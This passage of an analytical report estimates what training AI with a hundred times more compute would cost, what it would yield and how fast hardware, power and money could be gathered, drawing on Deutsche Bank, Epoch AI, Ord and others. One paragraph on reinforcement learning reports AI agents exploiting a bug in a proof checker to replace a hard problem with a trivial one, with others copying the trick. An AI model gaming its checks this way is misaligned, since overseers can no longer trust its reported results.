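The most recent cost estimate comes from a report on superintelligence that Deutsche Bank's research institute published in October 2026. Adrian Cox, a strategist at the bank, and Azeem Azhar, who founded the research group Exponential View, wrote the report, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普改稱超級智慧 德銀：真正的「超級智慧」或許永遠無法實現*. Press accounts credit the estimate to the bank rather than to either author.

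The $900 billion is the cost of hardware, and the training run itself would cost far less. Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026) sets out Deutsche Bank's calculation, which assumes that training an AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that the developer wants to finish in four months. This requires about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power.

The price per gigawatt is about $35 billion, a little above Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion for computing equipment alone. At the $44 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI and Huang give for a whole site, the full system would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

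To finish in four months, each chip would have to sustain about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 30 times what an H100 achieves when training with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips are faster, but a gap this large suggests that the bank also assumed a less precise number format, which lets a chip do more operations per second. If the training needed 16-bit numbers, it would take many more chips and cost more than $900 billion.

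The bank's choice of 10³⁰ FLOP matters even more. It falls near the middle of the working range for 2026 algorithms, but a requirement ten times higher or lower would raise the hardware cost to $9 trillion or lower it to $90 billion. The bank also defines AGI more loosely than this report defines human-level AI. Its definition covers systems that match or surpass people at particular cognitive tasks, and it reserves "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people in every field.

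Interfax's *В Deutsche Bank считают, что лучшие ИИ-модели к 2030 году будут "суперинтеллектом"* reports another estimate from the same document, of about 6 gigawatts and $300 billion to $500 billion of computing infrastructure. The two estimates could be compatible if the smaller system trained for longer. With the same chips, a 6-gigawatt system would need about 17 months to do what the 26-gigawatt system does in four. But the smaller system would cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the bank must have included more in this price or used a different cost estimate.

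The bank expects the cost to fall to about $200 billion for computing and power equipment and about $20 billion for the run. Sina gives the date as 2030, while Interfax says only that it could happen in the 2030s. The equipment would then cost about ten times as much as the run. At the same ratio, a run on today's $900 billion system would cost about $90 billion.

If chip price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, that alone would explain roughly all of the forecast fall from $900 billion to $200 billion in four years. The forecast therefore seems to include little improvement in algorithms. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the equipment would cost about $2.5 billion in 2030.

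Even without that help, spending could reach the bank's price for 2030 if it stays on trend. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion at the end of 2026, it will reach $20 billion in mid-2030.

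## Estimating what a hundred times more computation buys

A developer that has just trained a human-level AI and can afford a hundred times more computation has two rough ways to predict what a second run would produce. Scaling laws show how much better a larger model predicts text, and the pace of recent progress shows how many years the industry would normally need to advance that far. Both methods rely on data from models below human level, so nobody knows how well they work above it.

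### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws predict a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is higher when it gave a low probability to the word that actually followed. For the Chinchilla study of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

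loss = 1.69 + A ÷ N⁰·³⁴ + B ÷ D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and A and B are constants. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*, which shrinks as the network and its training text grow.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. With the best split, the reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Since 100⁰·¹⁵ is about 2, a hundred times more compute halves the reducible loss. The larger run would use about 8 times as many parameters and 12.5 times as much text.

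The total loss changes much less, because most of it is the floor. If the formula still holds for the largest runs of autumn 2026, which are thousands of times larger than any in the study, those runs would have a loss of about 1.76, and a run a hundred times larger would have a loss of about 1.72. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 17.3% to 17.9%.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses an older scaling law, which sets no minimum loss. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he points out that halving the total loss under that law takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve the total loss of today's largest models.

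A small fall in loss can still mean a large gain in ability. Most words are either easy for any good model to predict or unpredictable for every model, so much of the improvement may come in a few important places, such as the decisive step of a proof. Small gains in accuracy also add up over long tasks. Ord has suggested that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would take. If so, an AI that completes half of all 70-minute tasks would complete 99% of one-minute tasks, and halving its failure rate would let it do tasks twice as long with the same reliability. But Ord accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. And nobody has shown that failure rates fall in proportion to the loss.

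Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some of these jumps may result from how researchers scored the tests. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. In any case, no particular loss corresponds to human-level ability or to superintelligence, so the formula can't show how far apart the two are.

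### How many years of progress a hundredfold is worth

The other yardstick converts the extra computation into time. The number of years that the industry needs for a hundredfold gain in effective compute is:

years = log 100 ÷ log (g × a)

Here g is the yearly growth in training compute and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a hundredfold gain takes 1.7 years.

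| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years for a hundredfold, if training compute grows 4× a year | Years for a hundredfold, if training compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 6× | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The result does not depend much on the growth rates. By this yardstick, a company that repeated its training at a hundred times the scale would get the system the industry would otherwise have built one to two years later. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra. A tenfold increase in scale would gain half as much time as a hundredfold one.

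However, AI can improve without larger training runs. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at most things, but OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that pretraining stopped growing in late 2024, and that most of the later gains in reasoning came from letting models think longer. Repeating the training at a larger scale doesn't make the model think longer, so it might be worth less than 1.7 years of recent progress. It could also be worth more. Developers have found cheaper ways to improve their models since GPT-4.5, so there is little evidence of what today's methods could do with a far larger pretraining run.

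### What Davidson's gap implies beyond human level

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks requires 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to perform 20% of them. A hundredfold increase is half of that gap in orders of magnitude. If increases in effective compute keep bringing similar gains beyond human level, a system with a hundred times more than the first human-level AI would improve on it by about half as much as that AI had improved on the 20% system.

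The estimate of a 10,000-fold gap combines several weak pieces of evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that it would take two more improvements of that size to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, or about 100,000 times more compute. Comparisons between brains of different sizes suggest a gap of only 10 to 100 times. The gap could exceed 100,000 times if AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting a month to learn the rest.

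The value of another hundredfold increase in computation depends on the gap between the 20% system and human-level AI. If that gap is also a hundredfold, the increase would improve on human-level AI by as much as human-level AI improved on the 20% system. If the gap is 100 million times, the top of Davidson's range, the increase would cover only two of its eight orders of magnitude, or a quarter of the distance.

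The gap is also likely to be smaller if the first human-level AI is cheap. In the earlier example, a human-level AI needs 10²⁹ FLOP with 2026 algorithms and would cost about $9 billion to train by 2028. The largest runs of autumn 2026 use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the resulting models still can't perform 20% of cognitive tasks, the gap is less than 40-fold, and repeating the human-level run with a hundred times more computation would be a bigger step than going from 20% to human level. A low price therefore makes the repeat more affordable and gives some reason to expect more from it. This argument would be weaker if the models of 2026 could already perform 20% of tasks, because the gap could then be larger.

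### What could make a repeat disappointing

*Text* is the most obvious shortage. By the Chinchilla formula, a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should use about 300 trillion tokens, and a run with a hundred times more computation should use about 3,700 trillion. Genewein and colleagues mention open collections of filtered text that reach three trillion tokens. Developers' own collections are larger, but Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

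If the company had no more text for the repeat, it could put all the extra computation into a larger network. The reducible loss would then fall by about 36% instead of by half. Even an infinitely large network would cut it by only 45%, because the remaining 55% comes from the limited amount of text.

Models can write new training text. Repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output has made them worse, but developers can let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers and train the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by learning from games against itself. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that longer thinking could help produce such data for later models. The company in the scenario would also have a human-level AI to write and check new text, which no earlier developer had. Genewein and colleagues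 expect the shortage of data to slow progress without stopping it.

*Reinforcement learning* is a larger problem for a plain repeat, because it takes up a growing share of training. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), these stages gain much less from extra computation.

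Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using a hundred times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while using a hundred times more for thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more computation. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis, so Ord inferred the scale from the spacing of the tick marks. A later graph for o3, the next model, fits the same pattern.

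He then compares both with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model needs to think about 1,000 times longer to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in training. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does, matching the hundredfold increase in pretraining between GPT generations would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

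Suppose the company's first run divided its computation equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the company has no more text for the repeat. If all the extra computation goes into reinforcement learning, that stage grows about 200-fold. By Ord's ratios, the gain would match only a sixfold increase in pretraining. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that equals about eight months of progress, instead of the 1.7 years that a hundredfold increase in pretraining would give.

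This estimate depends on slopes from a few tests, mostly in mathematics. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* also argues that reinforcement learning has improved models after pretraining with little computation, even though it scales worse. Ord agrees that the gains so far were large for the computation used, because developers started from a very small amount. In February 2026, he thought they could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as pretraining, and then tenfold again. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027, so the strong results of 2026 don't contradict him.

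Reinforcement learning also depends on reliable scores. Software can check a proof or a program, but not a business strategy or a new scientific concept. Faulty scoring gets more dangerous as the model gets better at exploiting it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and organised a boycott.

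*The design* of the first system may not suit a much larger one either. DeepMind's Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Its successor, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters, was trained on much more text, and performed better with about the same computation. Such a mistake can go unnoticed at one scale and waste most of the budget at another. Moving data between chips also takes a larger share of training time as models grow, so a hundred times as many chips may do less than a hundred times as much useful training. A company could reduce these risks by first training at ten times the scale.

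### One larger model, or more of the existing one

The company could use the new computers to run the first human-level AI as it is. This would need no new training run, so the company could start using each computer as soon as it was installed.

Letting a model think longer can replace some training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. But the extra thinking makes every job more expensive.

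Suppose the first human-level AI can do a job for $100 of computer time. By the thousandfold ratio that Ord cites, that AI would need $100,000 of computer time to match a model trained with a hundred times more computation. The larger model, with 8 times as many parameters, would do the job for about $800. If the larger model's system costs $1 trillion and its run price is $67 billion, the training pays for itself after about 700,000 jobs. A company that wanted to replace workers across the economy would soon pass that number, but one with only a few very hard research problems would do better to run the existing model for longer on each problem.

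Longer thinking also has practical limits. A model that normally takes an hour would need six weeks to think a thousand times longer in a single line of reasoning. Ord points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of only a million tokens and has to summarise its earlier work beyond that. He guesses that extra thinking then becomes less useful and that adding more copies may become competitive. Genewein and colleagues report that today's models plateau fairly quickly when they think for longer, so they doubt that longer thinking alone could turn a human-level AI into a superintelligent one.

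Running many copies is more promising, because the company could run so many. A system that performs 10³¹ FLOP in a four-month training run can do about 10²⁴ FLOP per second. On Davidson's assumption that a human-level AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, that system could run about 100 million copies, and one a hundred times larger could run 10 billion. If the AI has to think for so long that each copy needs a thousand times more computation, the numbers fall to 100,000 and 10 million.

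Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. To do the work of 50,000 experts in one year instead of ten, the company would need about 500,000 copies working at human speed. The original system could already run that many under the lower assumption about what each copy takes to run, and the larger system could do so under either assumption. The harder part is getting the copies to work together as effectively as the experts would.

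Current experiments show that using teams of AI agents can be expensive. *SquidAgent* (2026) identifies two kinds of extra work when agents run in parallel: each agent has to rediscover what the others already know, and someone has to reconcile their results. In a translation task in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), the files were small compared with the background material, so a team of agents mostly repeated one another's reading, and a simpler loop cost less.

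*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of using the same number of tokens on competitive programming. A model that repeatedly checked and revised one answer scored about 0.49 at 160,000 tokens, while separate parallel attempts scored about 0.45. The parallel attempts took less time, and combining the two methods gave the best results.

Larger teams can still achieve more if cost matters less. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents worked on a physics problem. The swarms of five did at least as well as isolated agents using the same number of tokens. The swarms of 48 did worse at first, but eventually got better results after using several times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives one reason teams can help: each agent can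 concentrate on its own part of the problem, whereas a single agent may get confused when it has to keep track of too much at once.

A swarm of 48 agents is a poor guide to an organisation of millions. Human-level copies would be better at managing each other than today's agents are, and they could share everything they learned almost instantly. But if they are all copies of one model, they may share blind spots, and adding more of them wouldn't help with a problem that none of them can understand, though a larger model might solve it.

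### Whether a hundredfold is enough for superintelligence

The best argument that a hundredfold is enough comes from brain size. Davidson cites data suggesting that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolating far beyond the data, he gets about 120 more points for a brain ten times larger. He suggests that a model ten times larger might need a hundred times more training compute, the same increase as in the scenario. An AI 120 points above a skilled professional would be further ahead of them than the most gifted people are of the average. Human brains are also only about three times as large as chimpanzees', so modest increases in size may have large effects.

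The first human-level AI would already be superhuman in many ways. It only counts as human-level once it can do the tasks that are hardest for AI, and by then it will have had far more training than most other tasks require. On Davidson's figures, it would have used 10,000 times more effective compute than the first 20% of tasks require, and a hundredfold increase would raise that to a million times. The larger system would only need to improve greatly on the remaining tasks to be superintelligent.

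But evolution changed much more than brain size between chimpanzees and people, and among people the link between brain size and intelligence is weak. A network that grows tenfold may gain much less than a brain would. Repeating the same method with a larger network also seems least likely to help with the hardest tasks. If the first system is barely good enough at research because it has few suitable examples to learn from, a larger network trained on the same examples may improve only slightly.

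Genewein and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern AI trained on the same amount of text, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. A model trained on today's human knowledge might be similarly unable to move far beyond it, however large the model is. AlphaZero did discover new ways to play chess and Go, but those games have fixed rules and a clear winner. New scientific concepts have to be tested against the physical world, and a larger training run doesn't speed up experiments.

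They argue that scaling alone might work because intelligence may largely be a search for good predictions and plans, and more computation allows a wider search. They also give a counterargument, that searching every possibility quickly takes too much computation, even in chess, so most progress depends on better ways to narrow the search. They conclude that individual models will probably need new ideas as well as more computation, but that large groups of human-level AIs might become superintelligent through scale alone. Even then, they expect that scaling might have to continue through "many orders of magnitude", whereas a hundredfold increase provides only two.

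Repeating the training with a hundred times more computation would therefore be more likely to produce an AI that far surpasses the best experts in fields where software can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, than one that greatly surpasses people at practically everything. The second outcome is still plausible, especially if the first human-level AI was cheap and the company uses the new system to run millions of copies of the larger model. Exceptional ability at hacking or weapons design might also make an AI dangerous before it surpasses people at everything.

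## Checking how fast money can become computing power

A developer that raised the money tomorrow for a repeat with 100 times the computing power would probably have to wait years to start it. All the AI chips running worldwide in autumn 2026 have only about 30 times the computing power of the largest single data centre. The developer could quickly get part of the increase from existing machines, but would have to wait for factories and builders to supply the rest.

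The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × running time

A developer that repeats its training without changing the method can use more chips, use faster ones or run them for longer. To put numbers on each option, suppose the first run used all of Colossus 2 for three and a half months. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, is the largest AI data centre in operation. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put it at about 946 megawatts. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. One H100 equivalent is the rated number of 8-bit operations that a single H100 chip can perform each second.

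With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, this first run would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, somewhat more than the largest runs of autumn 2026 probably used. The multipliers below are relative to this run and would double if the first system were half the size.

### Running the same system for longer

Longer training needs no new equipment, and a one-year run on the same system would do 3.4 times as much computation as the first run.

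However, a run can't benefit from better chips and methods that appear after it starts. If price-performance rises by half each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a dollar buys 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed deadline should start training about eight months before it. Starting earlier would give it more training time, but it would lose more by using older chips and methods. Extra running time is therefore worth about a factor of two.

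### Diverting the developer's own machines

Leading developers have far more computing power than they use for any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. About 250,000 of these, or a seventh, were at OpenAI's Abilene site.

OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve customers. The research half was therefore about 3.5 times the size of Abilene. A training run that occupied Abilene for three and a half months would have used about 8% of the research half's annual capacity, close to the share that final runs took in 2024.

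These ratios probably still hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Because newer chips are more efficient, that would roughly quadruple each company's computing power in a year. OpenAI would end the year with about 7 million H100 equivalents, six times as many as Colossus 2, and the half it uses for research would be three times as many.

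The developer could redirect these machines within weeks, because they are already running. Pausing research would delay other projects, including the trial runs that the repeat needs. Taking the machines that serve customers would cut off most of the company's revenue, and in OpenAI's case around a billion users. Some of the machines might be unsuitable. Anthropic, for example, rents a mixture of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, which need different software.

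### Taking over other companies' machines

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The five leading developers together used about 6 million.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of chip sales, implies that the main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 33 million H100 equivalents were running by the end of September 2026, or 26 million assuming the longer installation time. That is 24 to 30 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

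Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a developer would need to deal with only a few owners to get most of it. But these companies have customers under contract, and several are building their own leading models. Google has the most freedom to act alone. It owned about a quarter of the world total, and its AI division, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that.

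Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 in May 2026 is the best example of a developer quickly taking over an existing data center. Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025. A developer would need nearly four deals of that size to add as much computing power as Colossus 2 has, and each deal would probably push rents higher.

A government could go further by ordering companies to pool their machines. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the country probably has about 24 million working H100 equivalents, or 22 times Colossus 2. China has about 10% of the total, including chips it makes itself, or about three times Colossus 2.

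### Whether one run can use many sites

Most of these machines are useful for a repeat only if a single training run can use chips in different places. In pretraining, each site can hold a copy of the model and train on different text. After every step, the sites have to combine their parameter changes to keep the copies identical.

Training one model across several sites requires very fast connections. By the Chinchilla formula, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would train about 1.4 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens. If each step covers 100 million tokens, a three-and-a-half-month run has 3 million steps of about three seconds each. Sending two bytes per parameter at every step takes about 7 trillion bits per second. Dedicated optical fibres between a few large sites can carry that much, but ordinary internet connections can't. Sites can share updates less often, but their copies of the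 model then drift apart, which may make training less efficient.

At least one company, Google, already trains across several data centres. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) ranks Colossus 1 as the largest working cluster, but makes an exception for Google because of its mastery of this kind of training.

Going from a few sites to most of the world's chips would be much harder. In Epoch AI's June projections, the nine largest sites of late 2026 together have about 7 million H100 equivalents, 6.5 times as many as Colossus 2, and belong to at least five companies. The world's other chips are more scattered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites that together hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

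Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Copies of the model can attempt tasks separately, send back the results and collect updated parameters from time to time. One person who replied to the 2025 question about the $10 billion scenario suggested that a developer might use the world's existing chips this way, but noted that nobody had shown it would work at that scale. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning gains much less from extra computation than pretraining does, these scattered machines, which are the easiest to add, would also improve the model least.

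### How long new sites take

The same reply estimated, from Colossus and Abilene, that it takes about nine months to construct the buildings, substations and cooling, and another two to three months to install the chips, or about a year in total.

Colossus 1 was built much faster, in 122 days from scratch. People typically consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). But Colossus 1 drew only about 300 megawatts, a third as much as Colossus 2.

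Colossus 2 went from no working chips in February 2025 to about 280,000 H100 equivalents that October, in less than eight months. Reaching the projected 1.1 million by July 2026 would take about 16 months in total. The Decoder reported that SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, got some of the power from a former Duke Energy plant across the state border in Mississippi. Abilene's first 130,000 H100 equivalents were running by late September 2025, but Epoch AI didn't expect the site to reach its full one million until November 2026.

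A year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first part of a fast project, but too short for a whole site of this size. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for gigawatt-scale sites as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Larger sites can take even longer to plan and supply. For example, Meta's Hyperion was in Epoch AI's records by December 2024, but its first phase, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents, is not due until January 2028.

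The estimate for installing chips holds up fairly well. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, but that period includes fitting out the building.

New spending is unlikely to produce a site much larger than Colossus 2 before late 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will have meaningfully more capacity until the second half of that year. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site with a hundred times the capacity of Colossus 2 would open in spring 2030.

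### Chips, memory and power

A system a hundred times larger than Colossus 2 would need 110 million H100 equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will sell about 33 million in 2026, so the system would take more than three years of output at the 2026 level.

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, which it etches onto silicon wafers. Specialised suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of world supply, taking the midpoint of the estimated range for packaging.

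| Component | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers, per quarter | 837,000 | 1,085,000 | 30% |
| Packaging capacity, wafers per month | 37,500 | 70,000 | 87% |
| High-bandwidth memory, sales per quarter | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 49% |

None of these grew as fast as the computing power of the chips sold. Better designs explain part of the difference, because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of Google chips shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled.

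Packaging capacity should reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, an increase of about 43%. For total computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each packaged wafer would have to provide about 1.75 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Memory may be the tighter limit, since SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

A buyer with unlimited money could outbid other customers for these components, but would still have to wait. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer takes about ten weeks to become a chip for sale, and installation adds weeks or months. Raising total output takes much longer, because manufacturers have to build and equip new factories.

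Electricity is the other limit. A system with a hundred times Colossus 2's computing power would draw about 95 gigawatts at the same energy efficiency. Even 30 gigawatts is about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assume, the same system would need about 35 gigawatts after three years. That is more manageable for the United States or China, but still far more than any single site can draw today.

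### Epoch AI's "Manhattan Project" calculation

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Their estimate assumes that the government pools the country's AI computing power and spends on the scale of its largest past projects.

They started with the budget. Spending on NASA peaked at about 0.8% of national output during the Apollo programme, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% of it going on hardware. An H100 provided 2.2 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations per second for each dollar, and they expected this to improve 1.3-fold a year. The money would therefore buy:

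0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

They then assumed a 100-day run at 40% utilisation and doubled the result because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. This gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and estimated that the United States would have 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They calculated that these could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the utilisation and 8-bit speed from the first calculation gives a figure closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, so the headline estimate still looks reasonable.

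The budget now looks modest. Epoch AI reports that, without a national project, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of national output in the first quarter of 2026, well above the Apollo programme's peak share. If chip sales stayed on trend, the United States passed 27 million H100 equivalents sold around the third quarter of 2026, more than a year ahead of the forecast.

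Berg and Ho's power estimate looks much too low. They calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which the gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply. But they seem to have reduced the power in proportion to the 40% utilisation, and chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity. At Colossus 2's ratio of electricity to computing power, the same computing power would need about 23 gigawatts. That matters less if the run can use many sites, since most of these chips already have power where they are.

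The assumption that has not come true is that the country's computing power would be pooled under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. They also warn that a large jump in scale needs trial runs, which take time however much money is available, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

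A pooled run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 80 times larger than the largest runs of autumn 2026. Much of that gap comes from the use of 8-bit numbers and from those earlier runs probably not using a system as large as Colossus 2. Under the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could do about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the pooled run would be only about 27 times larger than that.

### The largest feasible increase

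The table shows estimates of how much more computing power than Colossus 2 a single leading developer could put into one run, counting from autumn 2026 and assuming it can raise the money. The dates are for the start of the run, which takes another three and a half months.

| Time until the run starts | Best estimate | Plausible range | Every AI chip in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5× | 2–10× | about 40× |
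| 1 year | 15× | 7–30× | about 80× |
| 3 years | 70× | 30–150× | 150–500× |

The three-month estimate is the most certain, because the machines already exist. The low end assumes the developer uses only part of its research machines, and the high end assumes it uses everything it has and rents more. The main doubt is whether so many sites can work on one run.

After a year, the developer would have the machines now on order. The estimate assumes that the developer's total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold to fourfold a year and that it uses most of this power for the repeat. The estimate could be too high by a factor of two if shortages of memory or electricity delay deliveries.

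The three-year figure is only slightly more precise than an order-of-magnitude estimate. It assumes that the developer controls about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. That share would be about 100 times the computing power of Colossus 2 if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 30 times if sales stay at their late-2026 level.

A hundredfold increase is therefore possible in about three years, but the existing trend would produce about the same increase in that time. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, it would grow 125-fold in three years. A developer that spends as much as it can would get furthest ahead of the trend in the first year, when it could train a model three or four times larger than the trend would give.

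## Checking who could and would pay

Several companies could already pay for a $100 billion training system, but none earns enough to buy a $1 trillion one. For the larger system, a developer would need money from lenders and investors, who would provide it only if they expected the new machines to earn it back.

### What the largest companies can spend

In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Amazon later raised its plan to $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion, while Microsoft cut its plan to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. The total was $720–740 billion at the end of October, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Not all of this goes on AI, and none of the four puts its whole budget into one system. Even if Amazon did, it would need about four and a half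 years at $220 billion a year to pay for a $1 trillion system. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026 and more than any of the four planned for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The four companies have almost no spare income. In the first nine months of 2026 their operations brought in $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion to spare. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. Bank of America expects the large data-centre owners to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*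 (2026). They would have to borrow or sell shares to pay for any large increase beyond that.

Press reports in February 2026 put OpenAI's planned spending on compute through 2030 at about $600 billion, or $120 billion a year over five years. Much of that is rent. At break-even rents based on Epoch AI's typical costs, $120 billion a year would rent about $620 billion worth of data centres, and a $1 trillion system would rent for about $190 billion a year. A developer would need to convince whoever builds the system that it can keep paying the rent, but it wouldn't need to have $1 trillion itself.

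### Anthropic's money and its commitments

Anthropic is the best example of how much a developer can raise, because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, and business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion at the same price. The $107.3 billion total made this the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

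About $2 billion of this was for the founders' shares, going by the share counts in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That leaves about $105 billion for Anthropic before fees. The company already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The two sums total about $237 billion.

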